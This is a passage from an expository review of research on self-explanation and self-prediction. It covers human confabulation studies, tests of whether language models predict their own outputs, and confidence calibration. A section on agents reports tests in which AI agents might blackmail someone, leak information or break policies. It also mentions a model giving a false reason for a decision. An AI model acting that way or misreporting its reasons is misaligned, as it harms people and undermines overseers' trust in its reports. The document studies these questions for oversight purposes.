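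Not all of these objections apply to the stocking experiment. The interviewers asked for a reason as soon as people announced their choice, so delay is not a good explanation. The point about comparisons does apply, since each shopper saw only one arrangement and couldn't remember what she would have done with another. But that makes the problem worse for self-explanation, because saying that position caused a choice means saying that the choice would have been different in another position. If memory doesn't contain that information, people have to get it from somewhere else. Ericsson and Simon give a good defense of reports about what people were thinking, but they don't show that people can remember what caused those thoughts.

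### Reasons and causes

The philosopher Constantine Sandis defends the shoppers in another way. His *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons* (2015) distinguishes the considerations on which a person acts, which he calls agential reasons, from the causes that lead her to find those considerations convincing. A shopper may choose a pair of stockings because she mistakenly thinks it is smoother, and if she says so, she is right about her reason. The position of the stockings may explain why she thinks the pair is smoother, but it isn't her reason for choosing it.

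Sandis's example is Professor Moody, whose moods affect his grading without his knowledge. When he is in a bad mood, he finds a reference in an essay pedestrian, though he might have found it imaginative in a good mood. When he says that he gave a low grade because the essay was pedestrian, he is reporting the consideration he acted on. The mood explains why he saw the essay that way, but Sandis argues that it would be misleading to call the mood his "real reason".

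This distinction is useful, but it doesn't make the explanations faithful in the sense that matters for predicting or correcting behavior. A student who wants to know why her essay got a low grade needs to know about the mood, or she might rewrite the reference and get another low grade. Similarly, even if the debt was in some sense Claude's reason for both loan decisions, that wouldn't explain why the same debt ruled out one applicant and not the other.

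The distinction also doesn't cover everything the shoppers said. Sandis suggests that they might have answered differently if the interviewers had asked about causes instead of reasons. But Nisbett and Wilson report that the interviewers did ask about a possible effect of position, and nearly everyone denied it. Sandis would like to know the exact wording of that question, but unless it was very unclear, the shoppers made a claim about causes, and for many of them it was false.

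### Explaining a choice that one didn't make

The stockings study provides only indirect evidence against any individual's explanation, because the position effect appears only in the group. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues avoided this problem with a procedure called choice blindness. They later presented the method as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work. Johansson, Hall and colleagues wrote in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006) that the 1977 article was perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, yet no experimental research program had followed from it.

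*People confabulate with high confidence when their decisions are supported by weak internal variables* (2021) describes a procedure in which a participant picks the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter then shows her the face she chose and asks her to justify the decision. On some trials, the experimenter secretly swaps in the face she rejected. People then explain why this face is the more attractive one. Researchers have since found the same effect with economic decisions, political preferences and moral judgments.

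Choice blindness is a clear case of confabulation because the experimenter knows that something is wrong with the individual explanation. A reason for preferring the second face can't be why the participant picked the first, unless it mentions something the two faces share. But the experimenter has to trick participants to get this result. A participant who believes she chose the face in front of her may look at it and describe what she likes, while on ordinary trials she may remember her actual reasons. The experiments show that people can give a convincing reason that they didn't act on, and that neither they nor a listener can easily tell. They don't show how often this happens when nobody has switched the faces.

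A language model is in a similar position when it has to explain a reply that a developer inserted.

### Where people do better than observers

Recent evidence is more favorable to self-explanation. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to make 100 choices between pairs of rental homes. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, participants reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights by fitting mathematical models to the choices, then compared these estimates with the reported weights.

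In the classic model of such choices, a home's value is the sum of its attributes multiplied by their weights:

V = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₉a₉

where a₁ might be the size of the home, on a scale from 0 to 1, and w₁ the importance of size to this person. She chooses the home with the higher V. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone decides in this way. Morris and colleagues found that only 40% of their participants did. Others used shortcuts, such as choosing by a single attribute, and the researchers fitted separate models for these.

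The reported weights were close to the estimated ones. The average correlation within each person was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a study where people chose between real movies and then had to watch a trailer. About half of the people in the home studies relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Without such people, the correlations were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People were less accurate about which combination of shortcuts they had used. Between 35% and 47% identified it correctly, compared with 17% by chance.

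To apply the 1977 criterion, the researchers then showed each observer all the choices that one of the original participants had made, and paid the observers for accuracy. Even so, the observers' average correlations were only about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for movies. Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to guess the result of the home studies. The average guess was a correlation of 0.44, and only three guessed as high as 0.80.

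People in these studies therefore knew something about their choices that human observers didn't work out from the same evidence. It is still unclear what kind of knowledge this was. A person may know from experience that she hates small homes, or she may have decided at the start to choose by size and remembered the decision. Nisbett and Wilson would call both "private contents". Morris and colleagues think such knowledge is unlikely to explain the whole advantage. One reason is that people with more experience of choosing homes or movies were no more accurate about the weights they used. But they accept that their data don't rule this explanation out.

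A computer with the right statistical model could also have done better than the observers, because the weights that served as the correct answer were estimated entirely from the choices. The participants had an advantage over people who looked through 100 choices, but not over the statistical analysis used to score both groups. With a language model, an experimenter can train chosen weights into the model instead of relying on estimates.

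These results are compatible with those of the stockings experiment. Morris and colleagues put every relevant attribute in a table, told participants at the start to pay attention to how they made their choices, and then asked about each attribute by name. They didn't test whether people could report an influence that wasn't in the table, such as a home's position on the left or right. They suggest future tests with subtle visual cues known to affect such choices. If people could correctly report how a cue had changed their decisions, that would be hard to explain without introspection.

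Another study of choices with nine attributes found much less self-knowledge. Farber (2026) asked 471 people to make 27 choices between foods and to rank the attributes by importance. Only 12.9% ranked first the attribute that had mattered most in their choices, compared with about 11% expected from random guessing. People may understand their food choices less well than their choices of homes. Some of the mismatch may also come from errors in the estimated weights, since each person made only 27 choices. Morris and colleagues used 100 because their simulations showed that measuring one person's weights accurately required a large number of choices.

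### Predicting everyday behavior

Most people assume they can predict their own behavior better than anyone else can. In *Knowing Me, Knowing You* (Vazire and Mehl, 2008), 61 people rated self-predictions as more accurate than predictions by close acquaintances for all 25 everyday behaviors they were asked about, although the difference for laughing was negligible.

Vazire and Mehl then tested this with 80 students. Each student rated how much they did things like talk on the phone, watch television, argue or sing, compared with the average person. Up to three friends, parents or partners rated the same student. For the next four days, the student wore a small device that recorded 30 seconds of sound every 12.5 minutes. Research assistants listened to the recordings, about 300 per student, and counted how often each behavior occurred.

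Across the 20 behaviors that the researchers could measure well, the students' ratings had an average correlation of 0.26 with their recorded behavior, and so did the ratings from people who knew them. A single friend's ratings still achieved 0.23, so the accuracy of the people who knew them didn't come only from combining several raters. The two groups were often accurate about different things, and in many cases combining their ratings predicted behavior better than using either alone.

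These friends and relatives had known the students well, in some cases all their lives, whereas the observers in the applicant experiment had only a one-line description. The study shows that students had no overall advantage over people with a lot of evidence about them, but the students may still have known themselves better than a stranger would. The recorder could also pick up only audible behavior, which friends can observe too.

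How researchers measure behavior can also determine whether people or their acquaintances appear to predict it better. In an earlier study, people predicted events in their lives, such as forgetting an appointment, more accurately than their close acquaintances did. But the researchers learned the outcomes by asking the same people six months later. Someone who thinks of herself as forgetful may both predict and remember more missed appointments. The audio recordings avoid this problem because they don't depend on how people see themselves.

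### Intentions and what becomes of them

People more consistently overestimate how likely they are to carry out particular plans. Poon, Koehler and Buehler (2014), in *On the psychology of self-prediction*, stopped shoppers as they left a hardware store and asked how likely they were to finish their home or garden project within 30 days. Among the 130 people the researchers later reached, the average prediction was 92%, but only 75% reported having finished. Of those who had been 100% certain, 85% had finished. In a telephone survey about projects and leisure activities that people hadn't yet started, the average prediction for the next three months was 67%, but only 31% followed through. People over 40 were no more realistic than younger people.

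Poon and colleagues tested whether people make overly high predictions because they forget about obstacles. They asked some participants to rate possible obstacles and competing demands before making a prediction, and these participants' predictions were no lower than the others'. In the telephone survey, people rated the obstacles about as highly beforehand as they did three months later, so they hadn't underestimated them. The researchers concluded that people base their predictions on how strongly they intend to do something, and don't allow enough for how weakly intentions are related to later behavior. In the survey, stronger intentions went with greater overestimation. The evidence from the hardware store was weaker, partly because nearly 80% of the shoppers there gave their intentions the highest possible rating.

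An earlier experiment by Koehler and Poon found that different factors influenced people's predictions and their behavior. They asked people whether they would take part in an online survey to help with a student's research. Telling them that their participation was crucial, rather than merely helpful, raised their predictions but had relatively little effect on whether they took part. A reminder just before the survey had little effect on their predictions but substantially increased participation. People gave weight to the wrong cause when predicting their behavior, much as they can when explaining it.

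This problem largely disappears when people act very soon after making a prediction. The card sorters were also predicting their own behavior when they said where they would put their cards, and they were wrong about once in 3,000 trials. They had already decided what to do, and nothing had time to intervene. People predicting what they will do next month also have to predict their circumstances.

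Asking people to predict their behavior can also change it. Psychologists have found that people who say they will vote or volunteer may become more likely to do so. A prediction can therefore come true only because someone asked for it. To detect this effect, researchers need a comparison group that made no prediction. With a language model, they can avoid the effect by testing the behavior in a separate conversation.

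### How far the two abilities come apart

In several experiments, people who explained their own behavior and people who predicted theirs made the same mistakes. Students who read *Rabbit, Run* without the passage about the crib predicted that the passage would have increased the emotional impact, and students who read the passage said that it had. People are less likely to help someone in distress when others are present, but participants in experiments on this effect consistently denied that the others had influenced them. New people who were given a description of the same situation also predicted that the presence of others would make no difference to them. We would expect these results if both kinds of answer come from the same beliefs about causes. When those beliefs are right, as with judgments of intelligence, both answers should be right.

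These predictions are about the effect of one feature, though, so asking for them is close to asking for an explanation in advance. A person can correctly predict the behavior itself without knowing its causes, as the model that decides by postcode does in its self-simulations. A student could correctly predict that the drowning scene would upset her and still be wrong about the crib's effect on her reaction. Someone could correctly predict that she will take part in a survey without realizing how much her participation depends on the reminder.

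In experiments published in 1995, Timothy Wilson and Suzanne LaFleur found that people who first analyzed their reasons predicted their own behavior less accurately. This suggests that people don't normally predict their behavior by consulting an accurate account of why they act. When they analyze their reasons, they may think of the ones that are easiest to put into words and then give them too much weight.

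The human evidence therefore suggests that explaining and predicting one's own behavior are partly separate abilities, which can fail for different reasons but share some sources of error. We can't say much about how separate they are, because most of these experiments measured only one ability or measured the two on different behaviors. For example, the correlations of 0.80 for the weights people reported and 0.26 for predictions of daily life don't show that people explain themselves better than they predict themselves. The first concerns a hundred similar choices that people had just made from a table, and the second concerns four days of ordinary life that hadn't happened yet. Morris and colleagues note that their design covers only past choices. They could have measured both abilities by also asking the same participants to predict their next hundred choices.

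## Tests of models predicting their own answers

Self-prediction is easier to test in language models than in people, because a model can predict its behavior in one conversation and show that behavior in another. Many recent studies copy or criticize a test of this kind that Binder and colleagues posted in 2024 and presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025.

### Asking about a property of the answer

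Suppose a model has to name the next country in the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" and answers "Togo". In a separate conversation, the researchers show it the same list and ask for the second character of the response it would give. The correct prediction is "o". The model has to reply without a chain of thought, because otherwise it could write down "Togo" and copy the letter.

Other questions asked for the first word of the response, whether a number would be odd or even, or whether the model would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. Binder and colleagues used twelve sets of prompts. They fine-tuned each model on questions from six sets and tested it on the other six. For example, a model might be trained on lists of countries and tested on lists of animals. Each of the roughly 30,000 training examples paired a hypothetical question with the correct property of the model's own answer.

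To pass the test, a model must predict its own answers more accurately than a simple rule that always guesses the model's most common answer to that type of question. Before fine-tuning, the models were about as accurate as this rule, and only GPT-4o did slightly better. Fine-tuning raised average accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4% for GPT-4o, from 26.4% to 48.5% for Llama 3.1 70B, and from 16.3% to 37.3% for GPT-3.5.

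Part of this rise came from fewer refusals rather than better predictions. Before training, the models refused about half of the hypothetical questions, and the researchers counted refusals as wrong answers. After training, they almost always answered.

The averages also combine easy and hard questions. The trained GPT-4o predicted whether its answer would be one of two given options with 92.3% accuracy, but guessing is often right on that question. Its accuracy was 49.8% for the second character of its response, which has many more possibilities, and 8.8% for the third word, where it didn't beat the most-common-answer rule.

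### Comparing the model with an outsider

A model could beat the rule without any special knowledge of itself, because it could have learned its own habits from the training examples. Binder and colleagues therefore trained a second model on the same examples. For instance, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on Llama's behavior and then asked it to predict Llama's answers to new prompts. This test, called cross-prediction, provides an observer baseline. If both models rely only on what they learned from the examples, Llama should not be consistently better than GPT-4o at predicting Llama's answers.

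| Model whose answers are predicted | Accuracy predicting itself | Accuracy of another model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| GPT-4 | 48.6% | 34.9% (GPT-4o) |

GPT-4o is generally more capable than Llama, but it predicted Llama's answers much less accurately than Llama did. GPT-4o also predicted its own answers more accurately than Llama predicted them, so a difference in capability can't explain both results. GPT-3.5 was an exception, with a self-prediction advantage of only 0.8 percentage points.

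The researchers checked whether more examples or clearer wording would help one model predict another. In a separate series of runs, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped improving at about 35% after 10,000 examples. Telling GPT-4o that the questions concerned another model, instead of addressing it as "you", raised its accuracy at predicting GPT-4 by less than one percentage point.

The self-trained models also better predicted how much their answers would vary. Suppose a model continues a list of animals with "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. When asked many times for the second character of that word, it should answer "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30%. The training examples included only the model's most likely answer, so they didn't show these proportions. On the animal lists, the average gap between Llama's predicted and actual probabilities was 23.0 percentage points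 before training and 8.7 afterwards. The average gap for another model trained on Llama's behavior was 21.3 points. On questions about Llama's ethical choices, however, Llama's average gap was larger than the other model's, at 25.3 points compared with 19.5.

### Changing the behavior

A model that had memorized facts about its own behavior should keep repeating them after its behavior changes. To test this, Binder and colleagues took a GPT-4o model they had trained to predict its own behavior and fine-tuned it again on 1,000 ordinary responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no hypothetical questions included. This changed how the model responded to many prompts, including ones it had not seen.

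The researchers then asked GPT-4o about prompts where its behavior had changed. Its predictions matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time. On questions about its ethical choices, which have only two possible answers, 76% of the predictions matched the new behavior.

GPT-4 gave similar results, but the evidence from Llama was weaker. Llama's predictions matched its new behavior more often on average, but when the researchers asked whether its answer would be one of two given options, 69.6% of its predictions matched its old behavior. Using many more than 1,000 examples made models lose the ability to predict themselves.

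Training GPT-4o and GPT-4 on Claude's responses changed their answers, and their predictions changed too. This is good evidence that the predictions depend on the model's current state and not on a stored record. It would also happen if the model answered the original question again whenever someone asked for a prediction.

### The objection that a hypothetical question is a rephrasing

Critics of the experiment argue that after fine-tuning, a model may treat "What would be the second character of your response?" as "What is the second character of the next country?" It would then match its own earlier answer more often than another model would, because the same weights produce the prediction and the earlier answer. One critic compared this to splitting a dataset in half and fitting a linear and a logistic regression to each half. The two linear models may agree with each other more than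 with the logistic models, but that wouldn't show that linear regression introspects.

Binder and colleagues chose their questions to rule out the simplest form of this shortcut. A model that just answered the original prompt would say "Togo" instead of "o". They also point out that untrained models do badly, although rephrasing the question seems easy, and that a second model can't learn the answers even from thousands of examples.

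This reply only partly answers the objection. Finding the second character of the next country's name takes two steps, but neither has to be about the model. Models can also combine two facts about the world, for example to name the mother of the 42nd US president. And models that haven't been fine-tuned may perform poorly only because they haven't learned to rephrase the question.

The two sides disagree less about the mechanism than about whether to call it introspection. Binder and colleagues suggest that the models use self-simulation, which can count as introspection under their definition. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model introspects in the strong sense only if it also represents its own internal states, instead of merely using them. They compare this with computer programs. Every program uses values stored in memory, but some can also obtain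 descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions. On their account, a model that simulates itself has privileged access but may have no such description of its own states.

If the models predict their answers by producing them again, they could be like the lending model described earlier, which predicts its decisions perfectly but gives a false reason for them.

### Longer answers and unfamiliar questions

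If the models simulate themselves within a single forward pass, they should do worse when the answer depends on more text. In one comparison, the trained GPT-4o correctly predicted the first word of its response 61.6% of the time, the second word 15.1% and the third 8.6%. In earlier experiments, Binder and colleagues asked models to predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, the length of their answer, and whether their review of a film would be positive. Most models did no better than they would have by always guessing the most common answer.

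The film reviews are informative because a person who knows she hates violent films can predict that she'll pan a slasher movie without imagining the whole review. A model with similar general knowledge about itself should be able to do the same. The failures suggest that these models had learned to compute the beginning of an answer but had acquired little general knowledge about themselves.

Training on hypothetical questions also didn't significantly improve other forms of self-knowledge. The researchers asked GPT-4o whether it would change its answer if a user replied "Are you sure?", whether its answer to a question would be correct, and whether it would have answered a multiple-choice question differently if a user hadn't suggested an answer. Its accuracy on these yes-or-no questions was between 47% and 55%.

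Answering the question about the user's suggestion is close to giving an explanation, since the model has to say whether a particular influence made a difference. GPT-4o had learned to predict properties of its answers much better, but it hadn't become better at detecting what influenced them. This is some evidence that the abilities are separate, although the question also differed in form from the training examples. The model had to consider a two-turn conversation and compare what it did with what it would have done otherwise.

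### Predicting an output and naming a rule

Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset in 2024 to test what models know about themselves and their circumstances. In one task, models must predict their own output, and in another, they must identify which of two rules they would follow in responding to an input. According to Lindsey, several models, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4, did "somewhat well" at predicting outputs.

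If a model predicted its own answers well but explained them badly, prediction and explanation would appear to be separate abilities.

But answering the question about rules still means making a prediction. Without looking inside the model, a tester can tell which rule it followed only by checking which rule its outputs fit. A model could therefore answer correctly by working out its output and comparing it with each rule, without learning what caused the output. It might also fail because the comparison is too much to do in one step. In both cases, the result would reflect how well the model can reason about its output and would be weak evidence about its access to causes.

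One task may also be harder than the other for other reasons, such as the number of possible answers. In a better test, experimenters would train the model to follow a rule, then ask it about both its output and the rule on the same inputs.

Getting better at predicting outputs doesn't seem to improve a model's performance on the rest of the dataset. When Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o on hypothetical questions, its score for predicting outputs rose from 0.26 to 0.41, but its score on the whole dataset rose only from 0.47 to 0.48. A control version of GPT-4o, trained on similar tasks with worked examples in the prompt, scored 0.49 on the whole dataset.

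### Judgments about language

Binder and colleagues compared models that differ in many ways. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) argue in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that this makes a model's advantage at predicting itself hard to interpret. If models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, each will predict itself best even without special access, because no other model is as similar to it. The fair comparison is with another model that is almost identical.

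They tested 21 open models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters, without any fine-tuning. In the first experiment, they used pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". They measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure used the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences:

Δ = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

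A positive Δ means the model is more likely to produce the first sentence than the second. For the other measure, the researchers asked the model questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and recorded how strongly it preferred each answer. If a model has access to its own probabilities, its answers should match its own Δ better than the Δ of a near-identical model.

Some of the models differed only in the random numbers used to start their training, and the answers of one such model matched another's probabilities about as well as its own. Even within a single model, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25. After the researchers accounted for how similar two models' probabilities were, being the same model gave no additional advantage, and the match was slightly worse than they expected from the similarity alone.

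A second experiment gave the same result for a simpler task, in which models chose between two words to continue a text. The texts included Wikipedia articles, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words. The last two have no correct continuation, so knowing English would not be enough for a model to answer well.

Song, Mahowald and Hu identify a gap in the earlier evidence, since Binder and colleagues never compared a model with a twin. But their own test has a different weakness, because they ask the model which sentence or word is better, not which one it would produce. A model that can report its own tendencies might still treat these as questions about English rather than about itself. The researchers used them because linguists treat people's grammar judgments as evidence of each speaker's internal knowledge. The result therefore counts strongly against treating a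 model's grammar judgments as evidence of its internal knowledge, but less strongly against self-prediction in general.

### A self-advantage without training

*Me, Myself, and π* presents Introspect-Bench, a set of 796 test items covering four tasks. Atharv Naphade and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University released it in March 2026. They tested existing models without fine-tuning them and told the models to answer without a chain of thought.

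| Task | Range of scores across ten models |
|---|---|
| Predict a particular word of its own answer | 38.2–60.4% |
| Predict its decision on an ethical dilemma after step-by-step reasoning | 54.1–70.3% |
| Identify which of several similar prompts produced a response | 36.3–60.7% |
| Guess a secret word from clues written by another copy of the same model | 91.0–99.2% |

Only the tasks about words and dilemmas test self-prediction in the sense used here. In the others, the model has to infer an input from an output. On the clue task, all the models were right more than 90% of the time, so no model could do much better than the others.

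The researchers then gave models the same tasks about one another's behavior. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time (p = 0.021). To make it harder to succeed through general knowledge, they chose open-ended prompts and measured how much the models' responses varied. But they didn't control for how closely the models resemble one another, so the advantage could be the kind Song, Mahowald and Hu describe.

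The word task may also be easier than it sounds. GPT-4o scored 55.8% without any training, whereas Binder and colleagues' trained version scored 15.1% when predicting the second word of its responses. Some of the difference could be due to the prompts, since Introspect-Bench took those for this task from a collection of creative-writing requests, and stories often begin with stock phrases.

The results on ethical dilemmas bear on the rephrasing objection. The researchers had each model reason about a dilemma ten times and recorded how likely it was to choose each option. They then asked it to predict, without reasoning, what it would conclude after thinking step by step. They also asked for its immediate answer. If the model treated the request for a prediction as a rephrased version of the dilemma, its prediction should resemble its immediate answer. For GPT-5.2, the prediction was much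 closer to the conclusion it reached by reasoning.

This suggests that a model can do more than repeat its first reaction. But asking it to imagine careful reasoning may also make it consider the dilemma more carefully. The researchers found some support for this in a smaller model, Qwen3-32B. When it had to make a prediction, one of its layers spread its attention more evenly across the text of the dilemma, which they conjecture produces a broader analysis. If so, the model may come closer to its reasoned conclusion by answering the dilemma better, without knowing anything about how it tends to reason.

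The researchers also fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to particular prompts with randomly chosen words. They never trained it to predict those words, but it became better at predicting the first or second word of its answers. As in the experiment where GPT-4o learned from Claude's responses, changing the model's answers also changed its predictions. We would expect both results if answering and predicting use many of the same internal processes.

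### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they gave models different tasks. A model asked for the second letter of a country's name can work out the country and then find the letter, but judging which of two sentences is better English doesn't obviously involve the probabilities the model would assign to each. Another reason is that Binder and colleagues trained their models to connect a hypothetical question to the computation that answers the original one, while Song, Mahowald and Hu tested whether models make a similar connection without that training.

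Even after fine-tuning, whether a model has an advantage in predicting or explaining its own behavior depends on the task. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to predict the effects of edits to a prompt, and neither had an advantage over an outsider. Both are smaller than Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o, and the question is harder to answer by simulation because it requires comparing two responses, sometimes long ones. In contrast, *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that a model trained to explain its own behavior did so better than an external model trained to explain the same behavior.

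The result also depends on which model serves as the outsider. If the outsider is very different from the model being predicted, almost any advantage that model gets from being similar to itself will look like privileged access. If the outsider is a near-identical twin, the advantage may disappear even if the model predicts itself by simulation, because the twin's simulation will usually give the same answer. A fine-tuning experiment like that of Binder and colleagues, with a twin as the outsider, would help to separate these possibilities.

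### Newer tests of general tendencies

An overseer is more likely to ask how often a model does something, or how it would behave if the situation changed, than to ask for the second letter of its answer. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) tested 18 models on nine types of questions an overseer might ask. They subtracted from each model's score the score of a simple predictor that uses only the model's overall behavior, much as Binder and colleagues compared their results with the most common answer.

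They found that models do somewhat better than the simple predictor, and that the most capable models are not consistently the best. In one example, Claude Opus 4.7 was asked for the probability that it would use any of a list of standard functions when solving a programming problem. It estimated 92%, on the grounds that `max` is the usual approach. In five attempts, it used a listed function once and wrote the comparison by hand the other four times. The model had identified this option when making its estimate but treated it as unlikely. It seems to have described what a typical programmer would do.

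In another example, the researchers added a misleading sentence to a simple math problem. This changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. When shown both versions, each model said the added sentence wouldn't change its answer. Training improved overall scores in three families of open models, but Zeng and colleagues conclude from tests across models that the improvement may not come from privileged access.

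*The Quine Test* (2026) compares descriptions of a model's behavior written by the model itself with those written by an outside observer. In a replication with GPT-5.2, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, it found no detectable difference in scores between the two when both writers had the same information and instructions. The researchers had committed to this prediction before running the test. The differences for the three models were +0.019, −0.009 and −0.012, and the average score was about 0.8.

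### Predicting conduct on long tasks

Self-prediction would be most useful for AI agents, which carry out long tasks by using tools and reacting to what happens, because staging such tasks is expensive. But an agent's behavior depends on events it can't see in advance, and *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that there is little reason to expect models to predict themselves well in this setting. People learn how they behave by watching themselves for years, whereas a model's pretraining data contains no record of its own behavior because developers collect it before the model exists.

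Blandfort and Pawar's nine behavioral tests covered twelve models and included tests of agents. In two of these, models saw the opening situation and predicted how often they would violate policies as agents dealing with users. Their predictions had correlations of 0.11 and 0.22 with their actual behavior. The correlation was 0.18 for scenarios in which an agent might blackmail someone or leak information.

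The policy tests are well suited to detecting self-knowledge because models behave very differently from one another in them. When the researchers asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of "you", the correlations fell to −0.09 and 0.02, which seems to suggest some self-knowledge. But the average of what other models said about themselves predicted a model's behavior about as well as asking the model did, with correlations of 0.24 and 0.21. The question about "you" may therefore have prompted better reasoning about the situation without drawing on anything specific to the model.

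These low correlations don't prove that models don't know their own tendencies, because the opening situation leaves out most of what an agent will encounter. Several frontier models also behaved almost identically across the agent scenarios, which left little variation to predict. On four single-response tests, where the researchers could compare models properly, the frontier models Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were not detectably better at predicting themselves than smaller models.

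Blandfort and Pawar suggest why fine-tuning works for short answers but not for general tendencies. The forward pass that produces a model's answer also contains the information needed to predict that answer, and training can teach the model to report it. But no single forward pass contains the rate at which the model breaks rules across hundreds of situations. Training can teach the model to state this rate, but the model then has to store it as a fact, which may become outdated when its behavior changes. This explanation is consistent with Binder and colleagues' results, in which models succeeded on first words but failed on whole reviews, although nobody has yet confirmed it by looking inside the models.

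Instead of asking the agent what it would do, a tester can also run it in similar, artificially generated scenarios. In the blackmail and leaking tests, the agent's behavior in these scenarios had a correlation of 0.56 with its actual behavior, compared with 0.18 for its own predictions. The method did much worse elsewhere, and the correlation averaged only 0.14 across the nine tests, so a model's behavior in similar scenarios can also be a poor guide to what it will do.

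## Tests of models predicting whether they will be right

A model that reports 80% confidence in an answer is predicting how likely it is to be right. This prediction doesn't require an explanation of why it might be wrong. But whether an answer is right depends on the world as well as on the model. Anyone who can see that a question is hard can guess that a model will get it wrong, so accurate confidence may involve no self-knowledge.

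### Calibration and discrimination

If a model is calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. To measure this, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |c_b − a_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, c_b is the average confidence in the bin, and a_b is the fraction of its answers that are right. The best possible score is zero.

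The Brier score doesn't use bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer, cᵢ, and the result, yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better, and a model that always says 50% scores 0.25.

Discrimination is whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Assigning confidence at random gives 0.5 on average, and perfect discrimination gives 1.

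*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) uses two imaginary models to show that a model can be perfectly calibrated and have no discrimination. In the table below, which adapts that example, every model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. The confidence levels in the last row come from an example in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026).

| Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
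|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.160 | 0.5 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.160 | 0.074 | 1 |
| 100% | 99% | 0.198 | 0.196 | 1 |

The model that always assigns 80% confidence has a perfect ECE, but it doesn't help a user find the 20 wrong answers. Its confidence is just its average accuracy, which anyone with its test results could calculate. The model that assigns 95% or 60% has a worse ECE, yet a user who checked every answer with 60% confidence would find all the errors. Even the model that assigns 100% or 99% would be useful to someone who had learned how often its 99% answers are wrong. A simple formula can often correct poor calibration afterwards, but no formula can use the model's confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones if they all received the same number.

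### Whether an answer is true and whether the model knows it

Much of the current work starts from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which studied Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. It measured two kinds of confidence. P(True) is the probability that a particular answer is correct. After the model proposes an answer, the researchers show it that answer with the options "True" and "False" and record the probability it assigns to "True". P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it proposes any answer. To obtain this estimate, the researchers added an extra output to the model and trained it on questions that the model had already tried 30 times each.

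Kadavath and colleagues regard P(True) as a judgment about the world, since an answer is true or false whoever gives it. P(IK) is about the model, because different models know different things.

The largest model's answers were far more likely to be right when P(True), the probability it gave that its answer was true, was above 50%. But these probabilities were poorly calibrated unless the prompt included worked examples. The researchers also trained the model to predict P(IK), the probability that it knew the answer to a question. These predictions had an AUROC of 0.864 on trivia questions. When the researchers trained the model only on trivia and tested it on completing stories, the AUROC was 0.606. Adding story completion to the training raised it to 0.853.

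P(IK) could predict correctness well just by reflecting how hard a question is for everyone. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same size and design, trained on different text, using trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only A got right and 0.408 on those that only B got right. Model B's average was 0.477 on the questions that only B got right and 0.409 on those that only A got right. Each model therefore had some information about its own knowledge, but the differences were small, at about six percentage points.

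### Confidence in recent models

On a mix of questions, some recent models matched a human volunteer at judging whether their answers were right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, including spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic and questions whose answers a model could hardly know, such as the color of a kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103. The one volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Guessing at random with 25% confidence every time would give an expected score of 0.1875, and five models did worse than that.

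The researchers conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is not the best calibrated. Their evidence is weak, because the two leading models tied to three decimal places and the Brier score also rewards accuracy and discrimination. The five models did worse than a guesser even though some of them were reasonably accurate, which is better evidence that a model can know a lot and still judge its own answers badly.

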